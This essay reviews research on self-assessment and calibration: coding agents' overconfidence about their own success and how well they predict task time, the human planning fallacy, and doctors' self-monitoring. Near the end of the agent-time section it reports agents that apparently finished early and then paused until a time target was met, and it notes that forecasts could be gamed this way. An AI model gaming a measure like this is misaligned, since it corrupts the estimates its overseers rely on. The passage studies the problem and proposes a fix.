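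*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied longer tasks. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks that on average require changing 107 lines across four files.

The researchers used a separate instance of the same model to estimate the agent's success. This assessor could read the code but not run it. Before the attempt, it saw the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw a record of the work so far. Afterwards, it saw the task and the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). In a variant of this last condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

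| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
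| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The assessors were badly overconfident both before and after the attempt. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, including those of the versions told to look for bugs. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than any of them. Defective tests in SWE-bench Pro may have failed some sound repairs, but they would have to be very common to explain this much overconfidence.

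AUROC was higher before the attempt than after it for all three models, even though the assessor had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the assessor from what makes the task hard. One task involved a new dark-mode setting for a web browser. Before the attempt, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

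Average overconfidence showed no consistent reversal. Seeing the patch made the GPT assessor slightly more overconfident, the Claude assessor slightly less so, and the Gemini assessor much less so, because Gemini's average confidence had started at 99%.

#### Doubt during the work

Between the first and last checks, confidence fell on 71% of tasks for GPT and 97% for Claude. A manager could not rely on this drop to decide which attempts to stop early, because confidence fell on successful attempts too. Average confidence in successful attempts stayed within five percentage points of average confidence in failed ones throughout, and Claude's confidence fell a little further on the attempts that succeeded (46 points against 38). Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the later ones.

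The Claude assessor's average estimate then jumped from 17% at the last check to 61% for the finished patch. The working agent may have made real progress in the last quarter, but the assessor's material and instructions also changed. During the work, it read a record that presumably included false starts, and it was asked about signs of confusion. Afterwards, it saw only the finished patch and was asked to estimate how likely the patch was to be correct.

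#### Asking for bugs

Telling the assessor to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost per task more than doubled, from $0.23 to $0.52.

Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on good and bad patches, to see whether the assessors had become better at spotting faulty patches or had merely lowered all their numbers. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, which is essentially a uniform shift. A standard statistical correction of the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration, with an error of 0.01.

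For the other two models, the instruction may have helped the assessor find real faults. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. One patch for a library catalogue added a field to the list of data to fetch. The ordinary assessor gave the patch an 85% chance of being right. The assessor looking for bugs correctly noticed that a later step would drop the field, and gave the patch 25%. But neither model's difference between successes and failures was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

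Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether the assessors favoured their own model's work. Both assessors rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave GPT patches an average of 74% and Gemini patches 51%, while Gemini gave them 91% and 72%. GPT succeeded more often in the main experiment, so these ratings may reflect better patches rather than favouritism.

### When the working agent judges itself

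Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents after every action, such as opening a file or running a command, to estimate their chance of eventually succeeding at the task. The agents gave a final estimate after submitting their answers. The researchers tested ten set-ups, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs.

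All ten models were overconfident. For four of them, all OpenAI models, resolution was significantly better after the attempt than after the first action, as it is in people. In Claude Sonnet models, resolution improved early on because confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve. Resolution later fell below its starting level as confidence slowly rose on the failures too. It then improved significantly in several of these models when they were asked to reflect on the submitted answer.

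The Sonnet agents grew more overconfident as they worked, whereas the Claude assessor in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment grew more doubtful. The models and tasks were different, which could explain the contrast. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that an agent working on a repair interprets similar evidence differently from an outsider reading its notes.

Barkan and colleagues also tested models' confidence before any attempt, using 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before predicting whether it would solve it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

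In a further experiment, the researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in turn, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could solve about half, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Each model could see its earlier results. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. The models that earned more did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and they improved little at telling which ones they could complete. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, which suggests that the bad decisions came mainly from overconfidence.

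### Do agents really judge better beforehand?

There is only weak evidence that agents have better resolution before an attempt than after it. Kaddour and colleagues used only 100 tasks, so their estimates of AUROC are very uncertain. For GPT, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. All three models differed in the same direction, but that would happen about a quarter of the time even if there were no real difference. Judging by the width of the intervals, detecting a true difference of 0.05 would take between 1,000 and 2,500 tasks.

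The wording of the request also matters. When the assessor was asked to look for bugs, the apparent disadvantage of seeing the patch disappeared for two of the three models. Compared with each model's own AUROC before the attempt, Claude's AUROC afterward was equal and Gemini's was higher. GPT's did not improve with the new wording. Random variation could explain this change as easily as it could explain the original gap.

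A deeper problem with comparing these results to the human ones is that Kaddour and colleagues' assessor had no memory of the attempt when it judged the finished patch. People are thought to judge their performance better after an attempt because they remember how long it took, how hard it was, and whether something felt wrong afterwards. The assessor was more like an engineer reviewing a colleague's code without being allowed to run it. This design was sensible for studying how much the available information matters, but it left out the main reason to expect retrospective confidence to be better. Barkan and colleagues let the agent draw on its experience of doing the task, and found the human pattern in some models but not others.

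The tasks differ too. Participants in the dot experiment could not have predicted their successes, because every trial was equally hard. Software repairs vary widely in difficulty, so an agent that has read the task and the code has some basis for predicting success before it starts. Across 38 tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' ratings predicted failure better when a task mainly required recalling facts than when it required several steps of reasoning. The difference in tasks alone could explain a gap between people answering a question in seconds and agents working for a quarter of an hour.

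Overconfidence is the firmer finding, since it appeared in every coding model the two research teams tested, both before and after the work. Newer, more capable models may behave differently. Asking for an estimate both before and after the work may be worthwhile. For GPT and Claude, taking the higher of the two estimates gave a slightly better AUROC than either alone (0.68 and 0.65), though it made overconfidence worse.

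To test the reversal more fairly, researchers would ask the same agent the same question before and after each of a thousand or more repairs. Some agents would remember their attempt and others would see only the patch, and some in each group would be able to run the code. This design would separate the effect of having done the work from the effect of reading a convincing result.

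## Predicting when one's own work will be finished

People tend to predict that they will finish their work earlier than they do. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* and observed it even in scientists and writers who had often missed their own schedules before. Psychologists now use the term for expecting a project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar ones ran late. Language models also misjudge how long their work will take, but the newest coding agents usually overestimate it.

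### Late theses and unfinished errands

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, a best-case date and a worst-case date.

| Date the student gave | Average prediction | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
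| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses actually took an average of 55.5 days, excluding those of four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. More than half the students missed even their worst-case date, an error that Moore and Healy call overprecision. But the students had a good idea of which theses would take longest, since those who predicted a later date tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

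The students probably believed their own dates. In a second study, participants named a school project they meant to finish within a week, predicted when they would finish it, and said how sure they were. They were 74% sure on average, but 37% of the projects were done on time.

In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for doing the work, such as when they would start typing, and 3% concerned things that might go wrong. Only 7% concerned past projects, and most of those were successes. These figures are suggestive, but thinking aloud does not reveal everything that shapes a prediction. For example, the students seldom mentioned their deadlines, though their predictions followed them closely.

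Buehler and colleagues found that observers were no more accurate than students at predicting when the students would finish a task, although it is often said that other people predict our finishing times better than we do. The students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. They predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Observers who read about these students predicted 8.5 days, overestimating by more than the students had underestimated. The average size of the error was 2.7 days for observers and 1.8 for the students, a difference that was not statistically significant. An observer's later date is still safer to promise to a customer.

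### Why people expect to finish early

Kahneman and Tversky attributed overly early predictions to the way people make them. In what Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) later called the inside view, a person imagines the steps of this project and adds up the time. In the outside view, she asks how long such projects usually take. The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early because it leaves out delays that are each unlikely. If a building project faces ten independent risks of delay, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 65%, so a plan that allows for none of them will usually be too short.

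Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed instead that people do consult the past but remember it as shorter than it was. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that people underestimated past and future durations in similar ways, and that the underestimation disappeared when the task was new. This is hard to explain by the inside view alone, because people with no experience of a task have little else to go on.

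A third explanation is motive. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, emphasises that low estimates help promoters win approval. This may well explain the low estimates for some bridges and stadiums, but it doesn't explain the students' optimism. Buehler and colleagues told some participants that the study was meant to check their predictions, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. Wishful thinking is harder to rule out. When students explained why they had finished late in the past, their reasons were more temporary and specific than those they gave for a friend's lateness, which makes it easier to ignore a bad record.

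The most informative experiment on neglect of past experience used the computer tutorial again. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

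| | No prompt | Recalled past work | Recalled it and applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past made no difference to students' predictions unless they had to connect it to the current task. Making that connection removed the bias toward guessing too early, but the predictions were no more accurate because some students now guessed too late. Writing any pessimistic story might have had the same effect.

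People seem to predict how long a task will take more accurately from measured durations than from remembered ones. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told students how long they had actually taken on a similar task, such as counting paper or writing an essay, before they predicted the next one. In another experiment, people at places such as fast-food restaurants were told how long a task took others on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments, as expected if the memory explanation is right.

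The two sets of results may both be right, because they concern different quantities. Roy and colleagues studied how long people spend working on a task, while Buehler and colleagues studied when they finish it. The tutorial took an hour of work but nearly a week to finish. A student could remember exactly how long she worked on the last one and still be wrong about when she would start the next. Faulty memory is a good explanation for errors about working time, but errors about dates probably come more from interruptions and delays that people leave out of their plans. A coding agent that starts at once and works without a break faces few of these, so it is fairer to compare its estimates with people's estimates of working time.

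### Moving an estimate toward the base rate

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step correction. The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, finds the average and spread of their outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

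Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If r is 0, the forecaster should use the average for the reference class, and if r is 1, she can keep her own estimate.

Suppose a programmer expects a repair to take 4 hours. Her last 20 repairs took 10 hours on average, and the correlation between her estimates and the actual times was 0.6. The corrected estimate is 10 + 0.6 × (4 − 10), or 6.4 hours.

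Even that may be too short. The formula assumes that her 4-hour estimate means this repair is much smaller than usual, but the estimate may be low partly because she is usually optimistic. If she had expected those 20 repairs to take 6 hours on average, this one looks only 2 hours smaller than usual. The prediction is then 10 + 0.6 × (4 − 6), or 8.8 hours, assuming that her estimates vary about as much as the actual times do. She needs a record of her old estimates as well as her old durations to make this second correction.

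Planners of large projects now call this general approach reference-class forecasting, and training courses for forecasters teach a version of it. Choosing the class is the difficult step. A broad class gives a reliable average but mixes unlike cases, and a narrow one may contain too few cases to be useful. Even a plausible class can mislead. The students who had two weeks to do the tutorial remembered usually finishing such assignments about a day before the deadline, which would have meant day 13, but on average they finished on day 9. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that very different projects may be easier to compare by percentage overrun than by total cost. They also warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

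Another remedy is to make the inside view more complete. Kruger and Evans (2004) had people list the parts of a task before estimating how long it would take, which tends to lengthen the estimate by bringing forgotten steps to mind. This helps only if the original estimate was too short, and a list can't include problems that nobody foresees.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed-up

Experienced programmers can also be wrong about time after the work is done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, which tests AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor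 Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their completion time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Doing the work barely changed the developers' opinion, probably because they could see how long a task took with AI but had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. This error differs from the ordinary planning fallacy, in which people eventually see when the work was finished and learn that their forecast was wrong.

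The slowdown itself may be out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

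The follow-up doesn't undermine the finding that developers misjudged their own speed-up, because that finding compares beliefs and measurements from the same period. METR (2026) later surveyed people about how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work, and warned that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

### Agents estimating their own time and tokens

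Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that language models learn from their training text how long tasks take people, but cannot observe their own speed. He asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, most of them short pieces of writing, reasoning or code. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Estimates from two small open-weight models were too low and had no reliable relation to the actual times. GPT-5's estimates also seemed to reflect difficulty rather than duration. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder one finished sooner, it correctly identified the slower task only twice.

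These tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) found that people also overestimated the duration of tasks under two minutes, but underestimated that of longer ones. Longer tasks are therefore a better test of whether agents err in the opposite direction from people.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides that test with 222 tasks in coding, computer use and research. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each predicted how many minutes a task would take, then did it in a separate session with no time limit. The typical miss in the table is the average factor by which a prediction was too high or too low.

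| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average ratio of forecast to actual time | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Typical miss | 2.6× | 2.9× | 3.8× |

So these agents mostly overestimated, even on tasks of a length that people tend to underestimate, but their forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did worse in a pilot study that had them recreate existing programs from scratch. Both predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus happened to take 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and overestimated by a factor of four.

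General pessimism can't explain these errors. In the same pilot, GPT-5.5 overestimated the time it needed but also overrated the quality of its finished work by about 20 percentage points. Agents don't simply repeat human durations either. In another pilot, Fable 5 and Sol predicted that a skilled professional would take three to four times longer than they would themselves. Perhaps agents start from human times and adjust too little. Kahneman and Tversky described a similar mistake in planners who add some slack to an early date but stay too close to it.

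*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents systematically underestimate how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) they will use on a task. This resembles people's tendency to underestimate how long their work will take. An agent could underestimate the work and still overestimate the time. If it predicts ten steps of a minute each but takes 20 steps of ten seconds each, it has predicted half the actual number of steps and three times the actual duration. This is only one possible explanation for the findings, because the studies used different models and tasks. If it is right, agents may overlook setbacks much as people do, but work fast enough to finish sooner than they predicted.

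### Giving an agent its own record

Agents can judge elapsed time well when they have time cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long 23 finished runs had taken. When Sol could see the session's timestamps and other time cues, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without them, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.38, and the other two agents by about 2.6. Sol's and Astra's largest errors were mostly on short science questions.

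Neither Garikaparthi nor Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tried using such records to predict the next task. In one pilot, the agents could read a program's documentation, and in some cases explore it, before making a forecast. This did not consistently reduce their errors, and it lengthened Sol's time forecasts, which were already too long. More detail about the current task only adds to the inside view. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a method for estimating token use both at the start of a task and partway through, when the estimator can also see the steps completed so far. Those steps are a useful record of the current task, but the outside view requires a record of similar tasks.

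The published figures give some idea of how much a list of past runtimes could help. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, so dividing them all by three would remove much of the error. Astra's were only 1.4 times too long on average. Dividing those by 1.4 would remove the bias but still leave a typical miss of at least a factor of two, because most of Astra's error varies from task to task. The students who applied their past experience to the tutorial also made predictions that were unbiased but inaccurate.

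Training on past runs might help more, since the models Yax and colleagues trained learned which familiar kinds of question they got right. But runtime also depends on hardware and the speed setting a customer buys, so a record in seconds could quickly become useless. A record of steps or tokens should stay useful longer.

Rewarding accurate time forecasts would create another problem, because an agent can make its own forecast come true. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for a fixed amount of work, such as 20 minutes, Astra typically missed by a factor of only 1.18. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then paused until the time was up. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts could similarly overestimate how long it needs, finish early and wait. Scoring the forecast against a separate run, in which the agent has not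 seen the forecast, would prevent this.

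## Doctors' judgments of their overall competence and of the case at hand

Doctors in the United States have to keep studying to stay certified, and they choose much of what they study, so the system depends on their knowing where they are weak. Psychologists call a judgment of one's general ability in a field a global self-assessment. Doctors are rather bad at global self-assessment, but they may be better at noticing, in the middle of a case, that they are near the limit of what they know.

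### Self-ratings against observed performance

For *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (2006), Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues searched the literature from 1966 onwards for studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure. They found 17 studies, which made 20 comparisons. Seven showed a positive relation. The other 13 showed little relation, none, or an inverse one, in which doctors who rated themselves higher tended to do worse.

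The outside measures included written exams, audits of patients' charts, actors playing patients, and ratings by supervisors or patients. These five studies give an idea of the range (residents are doctors in specialist training):

| Who | What they rated | Outside measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Confidence in injecting a knee | Injection of a simulated knee | Correlation of −0.25 |
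| 67 general practitioners | Their medical knowledge | True-false tests | Correlations of about 0.2, not significant |
| 311 family medicine residents | The exam score they expected | The exam | Correlations of about 0.3 at best |
| 22 British doctors in their first year | 15 basic clinical skills | Supervisors' ratings, and an exam in which observers watched them work | Good agreement with supervisors, no significant correlation with the exam |
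| 178 primary care and emergency doctors | Comfort with diagnosing smallpox | Case descriptions and photographs | More comfortable doctors did better |

The 22 British doctors appeared to judge themselves well by one measure and poorly by the other. Supervisors may have formed their opinions partly from how confident each doctor seemed. Doctors and supervisors would also tend to agree if nearly all the ratings from both were 4 out of 5.

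The least skilled doctors and the most confident ones tended to judge themselves least accurately. The family medicine residents who scored in the lowest quarter on the exam were less aware of what they needed to learn. The British doctors judged themselves less accurately on the skills they performed badly.

The count of 13 to 7 is crude. It gives a study of 12 residents as much weight as one of 414 doctors. One of the seven positive results comes from a study of how well doctors recognised depression and anxiety, but the doctors who thought themselves most sensitive to hidden emotions were less accurate. Some of the 13 may be negative only because the studies were small. *Measuring Self-Assessment* (Ward, Gruppen and Regehr, 2002) cites an earlier review of 44 studies, in fields from law to dietetics, that found an average correlation of 0.39 between self-ratings and outside measures. A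 study of 22 doctors would miss a true correlation of that size more than half the time.

Correlations also depend on how much the doctors differ in skill. Suppose doctors' self-ratings equal their true skill plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as skill does. The correlation between self-ratings and skill is then 0.71. In a group whose skill varies half as much, such as residents in the same year, it falls to 0.45, even though each doctor's rating is as accurate as before. Davis and colleagues' review is therefore good evidence that a hospital shouldn't use self-ratings to decide which doctors are competent, but weaker evidence that individual doctors don't know their own strengths and weaknesses.

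### Are the least skilled the worst judges?

The finding about the least skilled doctors resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested undergraduates on logic, grammar and humour, and asked them to rate their own performance. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning thought these students lacked the skills needed both to do well and to see their mistakes. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar, for example, won't notice when they break it.

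Critics reply that regression to the mean and a general tendency to think oneself better than average would produce much of this pattern even if everybody had equal insight. For example, people on average guess that their IQ is about 115, when the true average is 100. Suppose that low and high scorers have equal insight, that their guesses have a correlation of 0.3 with measured IQ, and that both guesses and measured IQ have a standard deviation of 15 points. The lowest quarter of people will then have an average IQ of 81 and guess 109 on average, 28 points too high. The highest quarter will have an average IQ of 119 and guess 121 on average, only 2 points too high.

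The objection is almost as old as the finding. *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021) notes that Krueger and Mueller made a similar point in 2002. More recently, according to a reply in The Psychologist, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala complained that the typical study "double-dips" by using one test both to sort people by skill and to check their self-ratings. Juslin and colleagues had described the same problem, in which the test's error affects both steps, in studies of the hard-easy effect. Sorting people by a separate test would remove this shared error, but not the pattern in the IQ example, which arises because guesses are only loosely related to ability, however well ability is measured.

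Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) therefore tested for patterns that regression to the mean would not produce. If low ability impairs insight, people of low ability should make more variable guesses about their own ability, and those guesses should follow their actual ability less closely. Among 929 members of the public, errors in self-estimated intelligence varied by the same amount at every level of measured intelligence. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect was mostly a statistical artefact. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) disputes this, arguing that the even spread of errors probably came from the way they recoded participants' answers.

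A hospital can expect its weakest doctors to overrate themselves whichever side is right, but the remedy may differ. If doctors lack insight because they lack skill, teaching them the skill should also improve their insight. If all doctors' self-ratings are equally uninformative and somewhat too high, the hospital would do better to discount all the ratings and measure performance directly.

### Noticing a limit during a case

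Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who study medical education, think that research on self-ratings has tested the wrong skill, because doctors rarely need to know how good they are overall. They think doctors need self-monitoring, a moment-by-moment awareness of whether one has the skill or knowledge to act in a particular situation. A surgeon, for example, needs to notice when an operation is not going as usual so that she can slow down or call a colleague.

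*Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring* (Eva and Regehr, 2010) reports two studies that compared global self-assessment with self-monitoring on individual questions. Participants rated their overall ability and took tests of general trivia, in which they could answer or defer each question. The overall ratings correlated poorly with performance, as such ratings usually do. But performance was strongly related to whether people chose to answer a question, how long they took to choose, and how confident they were in the answers they gave.

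Candidates behaved similarly on the first part of the Medical Council of Canada's qualifying exam, where more is at stake than on a trivia test. They spent longer on questions they initially got wrong, flagged them for review more often, and changed their answers to them more often. These differences were larger for high scorers than for low scorers, so weaker candidates may have been worse at noticing their errors. But in *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*, another study of exam answers, even the lowest-scoring group had some sense of when it was wrong. It was right more often when moderately or highly certain than when its certainty was low, though its accuracy did not differ significantly between moderate and high certainty.

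Doctors can be poor at rating their overall competence but good at monitoring themselves on individual cases. Suppose one doctor gets 80% of her cases right with an average confidence of 70%, another gets 60% right with an average confidence of 85%, and both are more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones. A patient who chose the more confident doctor would get the less accurate one, but each doctor's doubts would still help show which of her diagnoses to check.

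The exam results may partly reflect which questions were hard for everybody. A candidate who slows down on a hard question could be reacting to its general difficulty without knowing her own particular weaknesses, much as Moran and Whiting's models mostly picked out the same questions as hard. Comparing each candidate's time with the average time on the same question would help to separate these two explanations. Patients benefit when a doctor slows down on a hard case, whichever explanation is correct.

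Self-monitoring can't fully replace global judgment. A doctor who ranks her cases perfectly from easiest to hardest still has to decide where to start asking for help, and if she is too confident overall, she will ask too rarely. She also needs a sense of her general level to choose a course or decide which kinds of patient to treat. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, argue that doctors probably need both calibration and resolution, and that researchers haven't yet properly compared their value.

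Self-monitoring may also change as skills fade. Pusic and colleagues found substantial overconfidence two weeks after doctors and students had learned a diagnostic skill, while *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill* reports adequate or even improved self-monitoring after six months. This may be because skill fades first and confidence drops to match it later, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

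### Confidence on easier and harder cases

Meyer and colleagues (2013) set a harder test of self-monitoring by asking doctors to diagnose whole cases. They gave 118 general internists four written cases, two easier and two more difficult. Each case unfolded in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results. At each stage, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

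| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

If a confidence rating of 7.2 out of ten means 72%, the doctors were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. That conversion may not be valid, because a rating is not a stated probability. Fraundorf and colleagues similarly object that labels such as "somewhat confident" have no objective meaning that can be checked against results. But a vague scale can hardly explain why confidence was less than a point lower on the harder cases, when the doctors got very few of them right.

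This is evidence against the idea that doctors reliably notice their limits during a case, although four cases are too few to show how often they miss them. The two harder cases may have been deceptive as well as difficult. Koriat's students were most confident in their wrong answers when a question led most people to the same mistake, and a patient whose symptoms suggest a common disease could mislead doctors in the same way. Eva and Regehr's participants, by contrast, faced many questions of more ordinary kinds.

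The averages also don't show how well confidence distinguished easier cases from harder ones. If ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a gap of 0.8 points would give an AUROC of 0.71. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the AUROC would be only 0.59.

The doctors' requests for help suggest that they noticed some of the cases' difficulty. Before the definitive results arrived, Meyer and colleagues asked the doctors which further tests, second opinions or reference materials they wanted. The doctors requested more reference materials on harder cases. But more confident doctors requested fewer further tests, which is dangerous when confidence hardly falls on cases that almost everyone gets wrong.

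Doctors may reveal more when asked what they would do next. *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information* worded its certainty options in terms of seeking assistance, on the grounds that clinicians don't normally ask themselves whether they are 30% likely to be right. This is closer to medical practice, but "I would ask a colleague" gives no probability to compare with how often the doctor is right, so such answers can show resolution but not calibration.

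### Three reports from a model

A coding agent can likewise report on its general ability, on a batch of work or on a single fix. A developer would have to check each kind of report differently.

| What the agent reports | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | It is good at repairing Python programs | Compare its ratings of several fields with its success rate in each |
| A predicted total | It will complete 70 of the next 100 repairs | Count the successes |
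| Confidence in one repair | It is 90% sure that this repair works | Measure calibration and resolution over many repairs |

Being good at judging one's overall performance does not imply being good at judging individual cases, or vice versa. Eva and Regehr's participants judged their performance on single questions much better than their overall ability. In Cash and colleagues' game, ChatGPT likewise judged its performance on single sketches better than its total score. With Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 apparently learned something about its average performance but not much about its performance on individual tasks.

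Models' general statements about their own ability seem the least safe basis for choosing between them. Moran and Whiting's comparison of pairs of models suggests that assigning a job based on claims of ability would mostly favor the model with the bolder claims, as it would with the two doctors.

Asking an agent whether it knows its own limits may not help either. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* compared people's general descriptions of their self-monitoring with their results on perceptual and reasoning tasks. Among people who performed equally well, the more confident ones claimed to monitor themselves better, and so did the worse performers among people who were equally confident. Confidence and performance together explained only about a tenth of the differences in people's descriptions, but the results suggest that such descriptions partly measure misplaced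 confidence. Developers could use the same method to test whether language models show this pattern.

Developers can check whether an agent's confidence reports are consistent before testing any of its work. If the agent is 90% sure of each of 100 repairs, it should expect 90 of them to succeed. If it predicts that only 70 will succeed, at least one of the two reports must be wrong, and developers have to test the repairs to find out which.

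## Which working environments produce well-calibrated experts

Experience makes some professionals good judges of their own accuracy and makes others only more confident. Psychologists often explain this by pointing to differences in feedback. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain usually knows within a day or so whether it rained, but a doctor may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, because the patient got better anyway or went to somebody else.

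Robin Hogarth, who studied how people learn from experience, called learning environments kind when feedback is prompt, complete and accurate, and wicked when it is late, missing or misleading. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes his example of someone in a kind environment, a meteorologist. His best-known example of a wicked environment is that of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

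A later version of the idea compares the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely. An environment with prompt, accurate feedback can still be wicked if the feedback comes from a different kind of case than the ones people later face.

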